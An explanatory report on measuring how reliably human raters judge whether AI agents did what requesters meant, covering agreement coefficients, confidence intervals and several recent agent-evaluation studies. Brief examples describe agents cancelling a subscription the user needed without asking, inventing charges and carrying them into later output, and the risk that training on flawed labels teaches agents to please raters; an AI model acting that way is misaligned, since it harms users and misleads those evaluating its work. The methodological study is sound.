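# How reliably people can judge whether an AI agent did what was meant

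## What people judge when they label an agent's work

An AI agent is a system that carries out a request through a series of actions, such as clicking through web pages, editing files or calling other programs. The result of each action shapes the next. People use agents to book travel, repair software and manage accounts, and those who build or buy them need to know how often the agents do what their users meant. A common way to find out is to have a person review the record of what the agent did and label it, usually as a success or a failure. How far anyone can trust these labels is a question about measurement and, more fundamentally, about what makes a request mean one thing rather than another.

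People in this field use terms loosely, so this section defines a few. A *task* is a request together with the setting in which an agent carries it out, such as a particular mailbox or shop website. A *run* is one agent's attempt at one task, including the full record of its actions and results. The *requester* is the person who made the request, and a *rater* is a person who labels a run. They are sometimes the same person, but often they are not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, calls a run a "trial" and its record a "transcript", and it warns against confusing the transcript with the outcome. For example, an agent may end by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

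A program can check whether a reservation exists, but this kind of check works less well when many different results would be acceptable. *AgentHorizon* (2026), a test set for automatic judges, gives the examples of a valid spreadsheet that lists its records in an unexpected order and a logo that fulfils the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Experienced reviewers can judge such cases one at a time, but they are expensive because a long run can leave hundreds of screenshots to read.

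### Four questions inside one label

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to "cancel the subscriptions I'm not using". The agent can see her email and card statements. It lists her recurring charges, looks up when she last signed in to each service, and cancels the four she has not opened for three months: a film-streaming service, a language course, a fitness app and a tax program. She opens the tax program once a year, in spring, to file her return. The agent then reports that it has cancelled four unused subscriptions. Is the run a success?

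A rater who goes only by the words of the request can pass the agent's work, because the user was using neither the tax program nor the fitness app on the day she wrote. But even the literal reading requires some interpretation, since "not using" doesn't specify a period and the agent had to choose three months itself. Developers expect agents to do this, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the real world. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper on what AI systems should be aligned with, Gabriel (2020) first considers an agent that does what it is instructed to do. He illustrates the danger of taking instructions literally with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. Agents can also read too much into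 a request. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith ask for requests to be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten.

A second rater might ask what the user meant. Most people who send that message want to stop paying for things they have given up, and on that reading the agent got three cancellations right and one wrong. *Intent match* here refers to whether the agent did what the requester meant, as distinct from what the words literally say. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, gives a hypothetical example of an absurd miss, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.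 *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of logs of programmers working with coding agents, describes a subtler and more ordinary miss, in which a developer asks for pagination, meaning separate pages to step through, and the agent builds a list that keeps loading as the reader scrolls.

Sometimes a user wants an agent to do less than a fixed test of the task requires. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), one user wants a fixed price confirmed before any offer goes out to a freelancer. An agent that drafts the offer and stops has done what this user asked, but it fails a checker that looks for a sent offer. A language model plays the users in this benchmark, so the example does not show how a real client would have reacted.

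People can also judge how the agent did the work, separately from the result. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives each run two labels. The *outcome label* records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The *process label* records how well the agent carried out each part of the work, given what it could control. If an agent finds the right product but a login page blocks it from adding the product to the basket, the process gets full credit and the outcome is a failure. The reverse can happen with the subscriptions. An agent could guess from the names of the services, never look at a sign-in date, and still happen to cancel only what the user had abandoned. The outcome would be good and the process bad. The agent in the example did look at sign-in dates, but three months is too short a period for judging a product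 that people use annually, and the agent did not ask before cancelling something that the user might struggle to restore.

The same event can also affect the two labels differently. Rosset and colleagues almost always count the outcome as a failure when the agent causes an unrequested side effect, such as buying a warranty along with the product, but they lower the process score only in proportion to the damage.

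People can also judge whether the agent's work leaves the requester better off. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment, but the request logs show that a payment that timed out has usually gone through and only the response went missing. An agent that builds the retry as asked will charge customers twice. The owner's request was sincere and clear, but it rested on a factual mistake. Gabriel notes that intentions can be irrational or misinformed, which is why he lists a person's interests as a separate thing to align with. An agent can also fail a task as written and still serve the person better. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test because it used a loophole in the booking policy to find a better solution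 for the customer.

Raters can easily confuse what a requester intended with what would benefit them. For example, a rater might say that the shop owner also "meant" each customer to pay once, and conclude that the retry module fails on intent after all. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the true requirements from the project's records and the behaviour of its code instead of from what the user had in mind. That works for a benchmark whose designers control the project, but it doesn't help a rater who has to say what the requester meant. Judging benefit also requires different evidence from judging intention. Suppose the subscriptions user had wanted to cancel all four services, having forgotten that the tax program held her past returns. The agent would have matched her intention exactly, but the harm would appear the following spring, long after the record of the run had ended.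 Similarly, Tang and colleagues consider only instructions and intentions because chat logs cannot reliably show a person's preferences, interests or values.

If a form has a single box for "success", each rater picks one of these questions to answer without telling anyone which. Two raters may then disagree about the tax program because one goes by the words and the other by the intention, though neither has misread anything. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the evaluation of AI should borrow its methods from the social sciences. In their terms, "success" is a *background concept*, a loose cluster of meanings. Someone has to narrow it to a *systematized concept*, an explicit definition tied to things that people can observe, before anyone writes guidelines, chooses raters or measures anything. If a project skips this step, a disagreement about what to measure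 looks like carelessness by the raters, and urging them to look harder will not settle it.

### Raters who agree and are wrong, raters who disagree when one is right

Suppose a project tells its raters to judge intent match, and three of them label the subscriptions run. They see the request, the agent's actions and four confirmation pages. All three mark the run a success because the user hadn't signed in to any of the four services for three months, so the services look unused. But she needs one of them, the tax program, every spring, and would say so if anyone asked her. The raters are wrong even though they all agree, and a fourth rater who saw the same screens would probably make the same mistake.

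Even careful people give too much credit to runs that look mostly correct. One of the annotators who worked with Rosset and colleagues later wrote of having done so. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set all the right filters but chose the wrong car, even though a cheaper one was visible in the results. Automatic judges can make the same mistake. *VeriCUA* (2026), which describes an automatic judge that gathers its own evidence, gives an example in which two other judges passed a run where the agent recorded three clips instead of the one video requested.

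In a variation of the example, the agent opened an email and scrolled past it about two hundred steps before the end of the run. In the email, the user tells her accountant that she will file with the same program next year. One rater reads the email and fails the run, while another misses it when skimming and passes the run, so they disagree even though there is a right answer.

*Agreement* is how often, or how closely, raters give the same label to the same run. Several coefficients measure it, and they differ in how they allow for chance. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences among the things scored. Raters who pass every run in a batch agree perfectly, but their labels don't show which runs were better. *Validity* is whether the label measures what it is supposed to measure, here intent match. Labels can be highly reliable without being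 valid. For example, if raters all went by sign-in dates, they would dependably separate one run from another, but by the wrong property. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), which applies these ideas to fairness in computer systems, presents reliability and validity as separate tools for finding where a measurement fails to match the concept it is meant to measure.

Validity is much harder to check than reliability. A project can estimate reliability by having several people rate the same runs and comparing their labels. Validity would be easier to check against labels known to be correct, but Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable labels that everyone accepts. They add that even commonly used labels may never have been validated. A project therefore has to gather several kinds of evidence, such as whether the definition looks reasonable to the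 people it concerns, whether it leaves out part of the concept, and whether the results fit with other measurements of the same thing. For intent match, it can also ask the requester, a source of evidence that most measurements of abstract concepts lack.

### What the labels are for

The most visible use of the labels is to score agents, when a developer or customer compares the share of each agent's runs that raters passed. Raters' scattered errors partly cancel in such a count, but errors they share remain. If raters tend to approve whatever looks finished, an agent that writes confident closing messages can score higher than one that stops to ask whether to remove the tax program.

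Developers also train agents on labels. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earns reward, and a label of "success" can serve as that reward. If raters passed the subscriptions run, training on their labels would make the agent more likely to cancel any subscription without a recent sign-in, for every user, including those with tax software. Rosset and colleagues conclude that without reliable verification, neither the evaluation nor the training signal can be trusted, and that the consequences compound.

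The third use is testing AI judges. Because human review is expensive, developers hand most of the judging to other AI systems, which they test against human labels. Anthropic recommends calibrating model-based graders against human experts, after which occasional human review is enough. Rosset and colleagues define the quality of an automatic judge as its agreement with an ideal human judge. In practice, each run needs a *reference label*, which the project treats as correct however it was chosen. Any mistake in the reference labels then passes into the judges. A judge that overlooked the tax program, as the three raters did, would be marked correct for that run, while a judge that noticed the problem would be marked wrong.

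### A question in two parts

Labels are consistent if another rater, or the same rater a month later, would label the run in the same way. Researchers can test this by collecting repeated labels of the same runs.

The other part is whether there is a fact for the labels to be right about. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity*, a paper on psychological testing, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. By this standard, there must be a fact about what the requester meant, and labels of intent match must depend on it. The labels from the three raters who agreed fail the second condition, because the raters would have passed the run whether or not the user wanted to keep her tax program.

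The first condition is harder to judge. Suppose the user never thought about the tax program when she wrote her message. If someone asks her about it that evening, she may say that of course she wanted to keep it, but if they first show her the renewal price, she may say she is glad to be rid of it. Theories of what a speaker means differ over which answer, if either, reports what she meant. Anthropic advises developers to refine any task on which two experts would not independently reach the same verdict. This is sensible for test writers, who can add whatever the request left out, but it helps less with real users' requests, where the agent has to cope with the omission.

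Disagreement among raters means different things depending on whether there is a fact about what the user meant. If there is, some of the raters who disagree are wrong, and more evidence or better instructions should make their labels more accurate. If there isn't, the majority label summarizes how people read the request, and training an agent on it teaches the agent to satisfy the raters.

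## Measuring agreement between raters

A project needs to know how much its raters disagree before it can find out why, but simply counting disagreements can mislead. Suppose two raters, Ana and Ben, watch the same 100 runs and each record, yes or no, whether the agent did what the requester meant. The table shows two invented batches, one in which agents succeed about half the time and one in which they nearly always succeed.

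| Batch | Both yes | Both no | Only Ana yes | Only Ben yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 45 | 45 | 5 | 5 |
| Lopsided | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

*Percent agreement* is the number of runs with matching labels divided by the number of runs. It is 0.90 for both batches. However, raters can match by chance. Two raters who tossed coins would agree on half the runs, and two who each passed nine runs in ten at random would agree on 82 per cent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) gives a more extreme example, in which annotators search a text of 19,000 words for the roughly 200 that report the renaming of a gene. Two annotators who each marked about 200 words, with none in common, would still agree on 98 per cent of the text.

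### Correcting for luck

*Cohen's kappa* is the usual correction for two raters. With Aₒ for the observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement expected by chance, the formula is

κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Aₑ is the agreement expected if each rater labeled at random but kept their own overall rate of yes and no. In the even batch, each rater says yes 50 times, so Aₑ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. In the lopsided batch, each says yes 90 times, so Aₑ is 0.82 and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44.

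*Fleiss' kappa* extends the idea to more raters by counting pairs. If c raters label a run and nₖ of them choose label k, the agreement on that run is

Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / c(c − 1)

If two of three raters pass a run, it scores one third, because one of the three possible pairs of raters agrees. Aₒ is the average score over all runs, and Aₑ is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all raters' labels that are k. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Cohen's kappa. Every run must have the same number of labels.

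Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (2008), point out that Fleiss's kappa, despite its name, generalizes an older coefficient, Scott's pi. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the raters' combined labels, while Cohen's kappa uses each rater's labels separately. When one rater is lenient and the other strict, Cohen's estimate of chance agreement is lower, so kappa is slightly higher than pi. Artstein and Poesio recommend Scott's approach for testing whether other people following the same instructions would produce the same labels. They still see a use for Cohen's, since a verdict shared by a lenient and a strict rater deserves more trust than one shared by two lenient raters.

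*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average distance between two labels of the same run, and Dₑ is the average distance between two labels drawn from the whole pool, whichever runs they belong to. For yes/no labels, the distance is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For a numerical scale it is usually the squared difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts for much less than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can also be calculated when some labels are missing. A run with only one label is left out because there is nothing to compare it with, and the other runs count in proportion to the number of labels they have. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four observers, twelve items and 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the values are treated as names, 0.815 as ranks and 0.849 as points on an evenly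 spaced scale, so anyone who reports alpha has to say which distance they used. For yes/no labels alpha is nearly the same as Fleiss' kappa, and for the lopsided batch it is 0.45.

*Gwet's AC1* has the same form as kappa but a different idea of chance. With K possible labels,

Aₑ = Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (K − 1)

For yes/no labels, AC1's chance term, Aₑ, is 2p(1 − p), where p is the pooled share of yes labels. It is 0.50 when the labels divide evenly and falls as they become more lopsided, whereas kappa's chance term rises. For the even batch, AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. For the lopsided batch, Aₑ is 0.18 and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, offers AC1 as a more stable alternative to kappa and pi.

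Many rubrics use scores from 1 to 5. For two raters, *weighted kappa* gives partial credit to near misses. For any number of raters, the *intraclass correlation* (ICC) estimates the reliability of the scores. A common version is

ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1)MSE + R(MSR − MSE)/n]

for R raters and n runs. MSB, MSR and MSE are mean squares, a standard measure of variation. MSB measures how much the runs' average scores differ, MSR how much the raters' averages differ, and MSE what is left over. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, sets out six versions of the ICC. In ICC(2,1), a rater who marks everything one point lower than the others reduces the result. In ICC(3,1) it makes no difference, because that version looks only at whether the raters' scores rise and fall together.

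The last digit in the ICC's name matters more. A 1 means the ICC measures the reliability of a single rater's score, and a larger number means it measures the reliability of the average over that many raters. In *Generative AI configurations across creative phases*, an experiment in art education, three experts scored the originality of ideas. The ICC was 0.678 for one expert and 0.863 for the average of three. A project that publishes the higher figure but has one person label each run overstates the reliability of its labels.

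| Coefficient | Raters | Copes with gaps | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | Yes, on the pairs that exist | Categories |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | Categories; ordered scales if weighted |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | Categories |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Categories, ranks or numbers |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | Categories; a sister coefficient, AC2, takes ordered scales |
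| ICC | Two or more | Not with the formula above | Numerical scores |

### When nearly every run succeeds

Ana and Ben disagree on ten of the 100 runs in each batch, but kappa is 0.80 in the even batch and 0.44 in the batch where each passes 90 runs. In the even batch, they would agree on 50 runs by chance, and they achieve 40 of the 50 further agreements possible. In the other batch, they would agree on 82 by chance, and they achieve 8 of the 18 further agreements possible. The same ten disagreements lower kappa more when chance agreement is higher.

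Many statisticians call this a paradox and a defect. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, find that the effect appears once one outcome makes up more than 60 per cent of cases. Most capable agents on ordinary tasks would be past that point. Zec and colleagues advise that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested the complaint experimentally in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement came from lucky guesses. They assumed that for every pair of raters who agreed on a wrong answer, another pair had guessed the right one. They then assembled 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings each, varying the difficulty, the number of categories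 and how unevenly the right answers were split between categories. As the split went from 50/50 to 99/1, average kappa dropped from 0.37 to 0.04, while true reliability stayed at about 0.55. Across the sessions, plain percent agreement tracked true reliability best, followed by AC1, with kappa, pi and alpha tied for last.

That is serious evidence against kappa, though less decisive than it looks. Zhao and colleagues define true reliability as percent agreement minus agreement by chance, which gives percent agreement an advantage in predicting it. They also assembled the sessions from a pool of ratings already collected, so the experiment is a weak test of whether people stop looking for failures after watching many successes in a row.

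Artstein and Poesio defend the low kappa. They argue that reliable raters must be able to tell the categories apart, and that when one category is very common, raters can agree most of the time without doing so. The test is then whether they agree on the rare category. They show that kappa in such cases is close to the share of one rater's rare labels that the other rater also gave. In the lopsided batch, Ana failed ten runs and Ben also failed five of them, so the share is 0.50. A small correction lowers it to 0.44.

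AC1 can also mislead when most runs get the same label, because it can be high even if the raters agree only by chance. If two raters each passed 95% of runs at random, without opening any, their AC1 would be about 0.9 and their kappa about 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, which compares several measures, includes a similar case in which the raters' matches all fall on one label. AC1 then stays very close to the raw agreement, while kappa can turn negative.

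A calculation with the two batches suggests that both camps are partly right. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge about 95 per cent of successful runs and 95 per cent of failed runs correctly, and make their mistakes independently. Their labels would almost exactly match the even batch if half the runs really failed, and the lopsided batch if only about one in twenty did. The raters are equally skilled in both, so it would be unfair to read the drop in kappa as a drop in competence. But their labels are less useful in the lopsided batch. A "no" from Ana is right about 95 per cent of the time in the even batch but only about half the time in the lopsided one, because there are so many good runs that she wrongly rejects about as many of them as she catches real failures.

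Part of the dispute is over what *reliability* means. *Do not force agreement* (2016), a reply to Krippendorff, defends the view that reliability coefficients indicate how far coders agree. If reliability instead depends on real differences between the runs, a low kappa is correct, because a batch of near-uniform successes contains few such differences. In practice, whether the ratings are good enough depends on their use. Ana and Ben both report a success rate of 90 per cent, so either set of ratings may be enough for someone who wants only that rate, but not for someone who wants to collect and study the failed runs. Printing the table's four counts alongside kappa and AC1 loses no information and lets each reader work out what they need.

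### How far to trust the number

A different set of 100 runs would have given a different kappa. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the interval is 0.68 to 0.92 for the even batch and 0.16 to 0.73 for the lopsided one, where nearly all the information about failures comes from fifteen runs.

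Gwet shows in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the standard variance for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS report, is invalid for building confidence intervals. A common alternative is the *bootstrap*. A computer draws 100 runs at random from the batch, putting each one back before the next draw, so some runs may appear more than once and others not at all. Each run keeps all its labels. The computer recalculates the coefficient, repeats this several thousand times, and takes the middle 95 per cent of the results as the confidence interval.

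This works if the runs are independent, but studies of agents usually have several runs of each task. If the request is "cancel the subscriptions I'm not using", every run may raise the question of whether a program the user opens once a year counts as unused, and Ana and Ben may disagree about it every time. Five such runs are little better than one for estimating how well the pair would agree on other requests. The solution is to draw whole tasks, with all their runs and labels, instead of single runs.

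The difference can be large. Suppose the lopsided batch has twenty tasks with five runs each. In an extreme case, the raters split on every run of two tasks, both fail every run of a third, and both pass everything else. Drawing whole tasks then gives an interval for kappa from about −0.1 to 1. The study effectively has twenty observations, only three of which involve a failure, so it cannot rule out either useless labels or perfect ones. Real data will usually fall between this case and full independence.

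Artstein describes a similar case in video annotation. Two annotators marked when people nodded, with a separate label for every twentieth of a second, so neighbouring labels were often identical. Alpha was 0.60 overall but ranged from −0.16 to 0.99 between clips, each of which showed a different person. Collecting thousands more labels from the same clip would do little to show how well the annotators would agree on another person. The same caution applies to *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, in which three evaluators scored four chatbots' answers to 33 dental questions. Its bootstrap kept the three scores for each answer together but resampled the 132 answers independently, so its intervals are too narrow if some questions are harder to score than others whichever chatbot answers.

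Even an interval based on whole tasks reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, objects that earlier variance formulas leave out the variation that comes from the choice of raters. Artstein notes that bootstrapping the raters as well does not solve this, because a rater drawn twice would be compared with herself. He suggests calculating the coefficient for every pair and trio of raters. Among five people who judged computer-generated sentences, alpha was 0.708 for the whole group but ranged from 0.593 to 0.801 between pairs. Researchers with only two raters get one such pairwise value and cannot tell whether it falls near the low or high end of the range.

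### Pass marks

The best-known scale for judging a value such as 0.44 comes from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 divided kappa into bands: up to 0.20 is "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, they acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a guideline. Krippendorff set a stricter standard for alpha, with 0.80 for good reliability and 0.67 for tentative conclusions, and later called even 0.80 a pretty low standard. Artstein and Poesio reviewed a decade of such thresholds in their field and described deciding what level is adequate as "little more than a black art".

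The lopsided batch shows some of the problems with treating a convention as a pass mark. Its kappa is "moderate", its AC1 would be "almost perfect", and the interval for kappa runs from "slight" to "substantial" even before allowing for repeated tasks. The two coefficients can fall in different bands on real data too. In a study of psychiatric diagnoses, *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 on the same judgments. The bands were made for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying them to AC1 at all. A project that has to clear 0.80 can often do so without improving its labels, by choosing another coefficient or a more evenly balanced batch.

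A study can also let its raters discuss their disagreements. *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025) argues against using agreement as a gatekeeper for data quality, and describes a project in which two experts labelled texts for factual consistency and then discussed every case on which they differed. Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.486 to 0.851. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but 0.486 is the number to report as an estimate of how well two other experts would agree, because it was measured while the raters were still working independently.

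The level of agreement a project needs also depends on what it will do with the labels. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which learning algorithms performed well despite a lot of random disagreement but poorly with smaller amounts that followed a pattern. The simulations used artificial errors, so they show only that this can happen. Still, that is a reason not to reuse a threshold set for scoring agents when training them.

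Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, propose a better way to choose the minimum acceptable level of agreement. They took 300 time measurements from a video task, added known amounts of systematic and random error to create 4,900 hypothetical evaluators, and calculated how much error corresponds to each level of agreement. Researchers comparing agents could do the same with their own labels by simulating raters of varying accuracy, measuring how often the simulated labels would rank the worse agent first, and deciding how often that would be acceptable.

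### Where the disagreement comes from

A coefficient can also be high because raters agree on the difference between two kinds of item, even if they disagree about the items within one kind. Artstein reports a study in which four people scored how coherent a virtual character's replies were. Alpha was 0.786, which most readers would accept. About half the replies were evasions, which the character used when it had not understood the question, and the rest were direct answers. Alpha was 0.794 for the direct answers but only 0.097 for the evasions. The raters could tell that evasions were generally less coherent than answers, which raised the overall figure, but they could not tell a better evasion from a worse one. The same could easily happen with agents' runs. If a batch mixes runs that crashed at the first step with runs that finished, raters will have no trouble separating the two, and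 the coefficient may be high even if they agree on nothing about the finished runs.

A low coefficient does not show what to fix. The ten splits in the lopsided batch could be slips scattered over ten different tasks, in which case more raters per run would help. They could instead all come from two vague requests, or from runs where the agent reached the goal but also did something nobody had asked for, and Ana and Ben may consistently disagree about whether that counts. Kappa is 0.44 in all three cases. Estimating how much each source contributes to the variation takes several raters, several runs per task and scores on separate criteria.

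The agreement score also doesn't distinguish mistakes from reasonable differences of opinion. In *Meaning multiplicity and valid disagreement in textual measurement*, Baden, Boxman-Shabtai and colleagues challenge the assumption that every text has one correct classification. They argue that some disagreement is valid because it comes from ambiguity in the text itself. If a request allows two readings and each rater takes a different one, the formulas above treat the disagreement the same way as if one rater had missed an email.

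## How far raters agree about agents today

In recent studies of web and phone agents, two people judging whether an agent completed its task agreed on almost nine runs in ten. Raters agree less on whether the agent should have acted as it did. Two raters who judged the same customer-service runs had a kappa of 0.69 on whether the agent handled the request correctly, but only about 0.31 on whether it followed the company's policy.

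### Did the agent complete the task?

For *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) collected 1,302 runs by four web agents and had six web-agent researchers label them. For each run, a rater read the request, stepped through the screenshots, the actions and the agent's stated reasoning, and answered whether the actions achieved the goal. The correct label sometimes depends on a detail that a careful reader can check. In one run, a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent finds the right cereal and adds it to the cart but stops without buying it, so the run is a failure.

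Most runs had a single expert rater. A second expert labelled only the runs of one agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on one collection of websites, WebArena, and agreed with the first on 89.3 per cent of them. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) reanalysed the data, counted 84 runs with two labels in the test portion, and calculated a kappa of 0.78. Agreement on 89.3 per cent of 84 runs means nine disagreements, and the kappa's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.92. The kappa covers only one agent and roughly 6 per cent of the runs.

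Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected repeated labels much more widely. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by four agents in 59 Android apps, with two to four students judging each run independently. They could replay the run as a video or go through it step by step. On average, a pair of raters agreed on 88.4 per cent of runs. Wang and colleagues give no kappa for these labels, but it can be estimated at about 0.77, since 52.8 per cent of runs are successes in the final labels and two raters labelling at random at that rate would agree about half the time.

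The two groups got nearly the same result with different devices, agents and raters. If two raters make mistakes equally often and independently, agreement of 88 or 89 per cent means that each is right about 94 per cent of the time. This estimate is optimistic because raters can also make the same mistakes, as they did with the cancelled tax program.

These studies are mainly about automatic judges, so some of their figures are easy to mistake for agreement between people. The best automatic judge that Wang and colleagues tested matched the final human labels on 90.9 per cent of runs. That is higher than the raters' agreement with each other, which is possible because the raters discussed disputed runs before agreeing on a final label. Wang and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.957 between two people, but those two were sorting 30 mistakes by automatic judges into seven kinds of cause,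 not judging whether an agent had succeeded.

### Two people, 120 runs, three questions

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared different questions by asking them of the same raters about the same runs. The runs come from tau2-bench, a test set in which an agent handles customer service for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, and can read and change a database. A written policy sets out which changes it may make and under what conditions. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the policy does not allow the agent to cancel, the agent should refuse.

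Im drew 120 runs from a pool of 2,160. The raters were Im and a product manager at the same company who had taken no part in designing the study. For each run, both saw the policy, the customer's situation, the full conversation and every change the agent had made to the database. They did not see the benchmark's answer key or the verdict of any automatic evaluator. They practised on one run from outside the sample, finalised the instructions, and then labelled all 120 runs separately.

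They answered yes or no to three questions about each run:

- *Task correctness:* did the agent handle the customer's request correctly in the end? Properly refusing a request that the policy forbids counts as a yes.
- *Commitment:* was the agent right to change the database, or right to leave it alone?
- *Policy compliance:* did the agent avoid breaking the policy?

A single run can get different answers to different questions. If an agent confirms the right change with the customer but applies it to the wrong item, raters following the instructions should answer "no" for task correctness and commitment, and "yes" for policy compliance.

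The raters agreed on task correctness in 101 of the 120 runs (kappa 0.686), on commitment in 90 (0.477) and on policy compliance in 78 (0.317). With only 120 runs, these kappas are imprecise. The 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.56 to 0.82 for task correctness and 0.15 to 0.48 for policy compliance, and both would probably be wider after allowing for runs that share a task. Still, the raters disagreed far more often about policy compliance (42 runs) than about task correctness (19 runs).

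Im had planned what to do if agreement was low. The two raters held one meeting about the policy question and settled on the rule that a run complies if its final state complies, even if the agent made a mistake on the way and corrected it. Suppose an agent promises a refund that the policy forbids and withdraws the promise two messages later. Before the meeting, a rater could reasonably have called this a violation, but under the new rule the run complies. The raters then separately relabelled all 120 runs on this question. They agreed on 89, which raised raw agreement from 0.650 to 0.742, but kappa fell slightly to 0.306.

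This can happen because kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Both raters answered "compliant" more often after the meeting, so they would have agreed more often by chance. The chance figures below are calculated from Im's published values.

| Policy question | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Agreement beyond chance | Most possible beyond chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
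| Before the meeting | 0.650 | 0.488 | 0.162 | 0.512 | 0.317 |
| After the meeting | 0.742 | 0.628 | 0.114 | 0.372 | 0.306 |

Observed agreement rose by 0.09 and chance agreement by 0.14. Gwet's AC1, whose chance term falls as labels become lopsided, rose from 0.315 to 0.595. The meeting would seem to have achieved nothing if judged by kappa alone, but to have nearly solved the problem if judged only by AC1.

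The underlying counts are more informative than either coefficient. Im does not report them, but only one set of whole numbers fits the second-round values. Both raters judged 76 runs compliant and 13 to be violations. One rater alone reported a violation in another 24 runs, and the other rater alone did so in 7. When one rater reported a violation, the other agreed only 46 per cent of the time. The same kind of calculation gives at least 59 per cent before the meeting, so agreement on violations fell after the meeting, while agreement on compliant runs rose.

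The meeting did not necessarily make the raters worse judges, because the new rule probably moved the easiest disputes, such as a mistake the agent soon corrected, into the compliant group and left the harder ones. But anyone collecting policy violations to study them or to train an agent to avoid them would find little agreement about which runs to include.

The first round gives better evidence that policy was the hardest of the three questions. Policy had the lowest raw agreement, kappa and AC1 in that round, and the comparison is fairer because the raters later got a second attempt only at policy. After the meeting, they disagreed on almost the same number of runs for policy (31) as for commitment (30). Kappa was then much lower for policy than for commitment, but AC1 was higher (0.595 against 0.526).

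Most of the disagreements went in one direction. The same reconstruction for task correctness shows that the same rater said "yes" in 17 of the 19 disputed runs. The figure was 21 of 30 for commitment and 24 of 31 for policy after the meeting. Careless errors would have split more evenly. One rater seems to have been more lenient on each question, though the coefficients cannot show whether it was the same person each time.

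Even after the second round, the two raters disagreed on at least one question in 62 of the 120 runs. They settled all of these disagreements in a further meeting and wrote down a reason for each decision. Im still makes no claim about which automatic evaluator judges policy compliance best. That seems right, given how much the two raters differed.

### Where did a failed run go wrong?

Raters agree closely on some questions that take a lot of work to answer. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), ten graduate researchers in AI examined 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer. They looked for the step that caused the failure, the type of mistake, and the step at which the agent became aware of it. The runs average about 60 steps, and the cause can be far from the visible damage. In one run, an agent auditing a user's subscriptions skipped seven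 real automatic payments and invented charges at step 14. These charges went into a saved memo and, about 50 steps later, into a draft post. A rater who looked only at the end of the run would see that the post was wrong but not why.

Hu and colleagues report kappas between 0.77 and 0.88 and raw agreement of "up to 98.6%". The kappas are the better guide. If any of them belongs to the question with 98.6% agreement, raters would have agreed on it at least 88% of the time by chance, so nearly every run must have had the same answer. That question can't have been which of the four main types of mistake a run contained, since the most common type accounts for only 36% of the failures.

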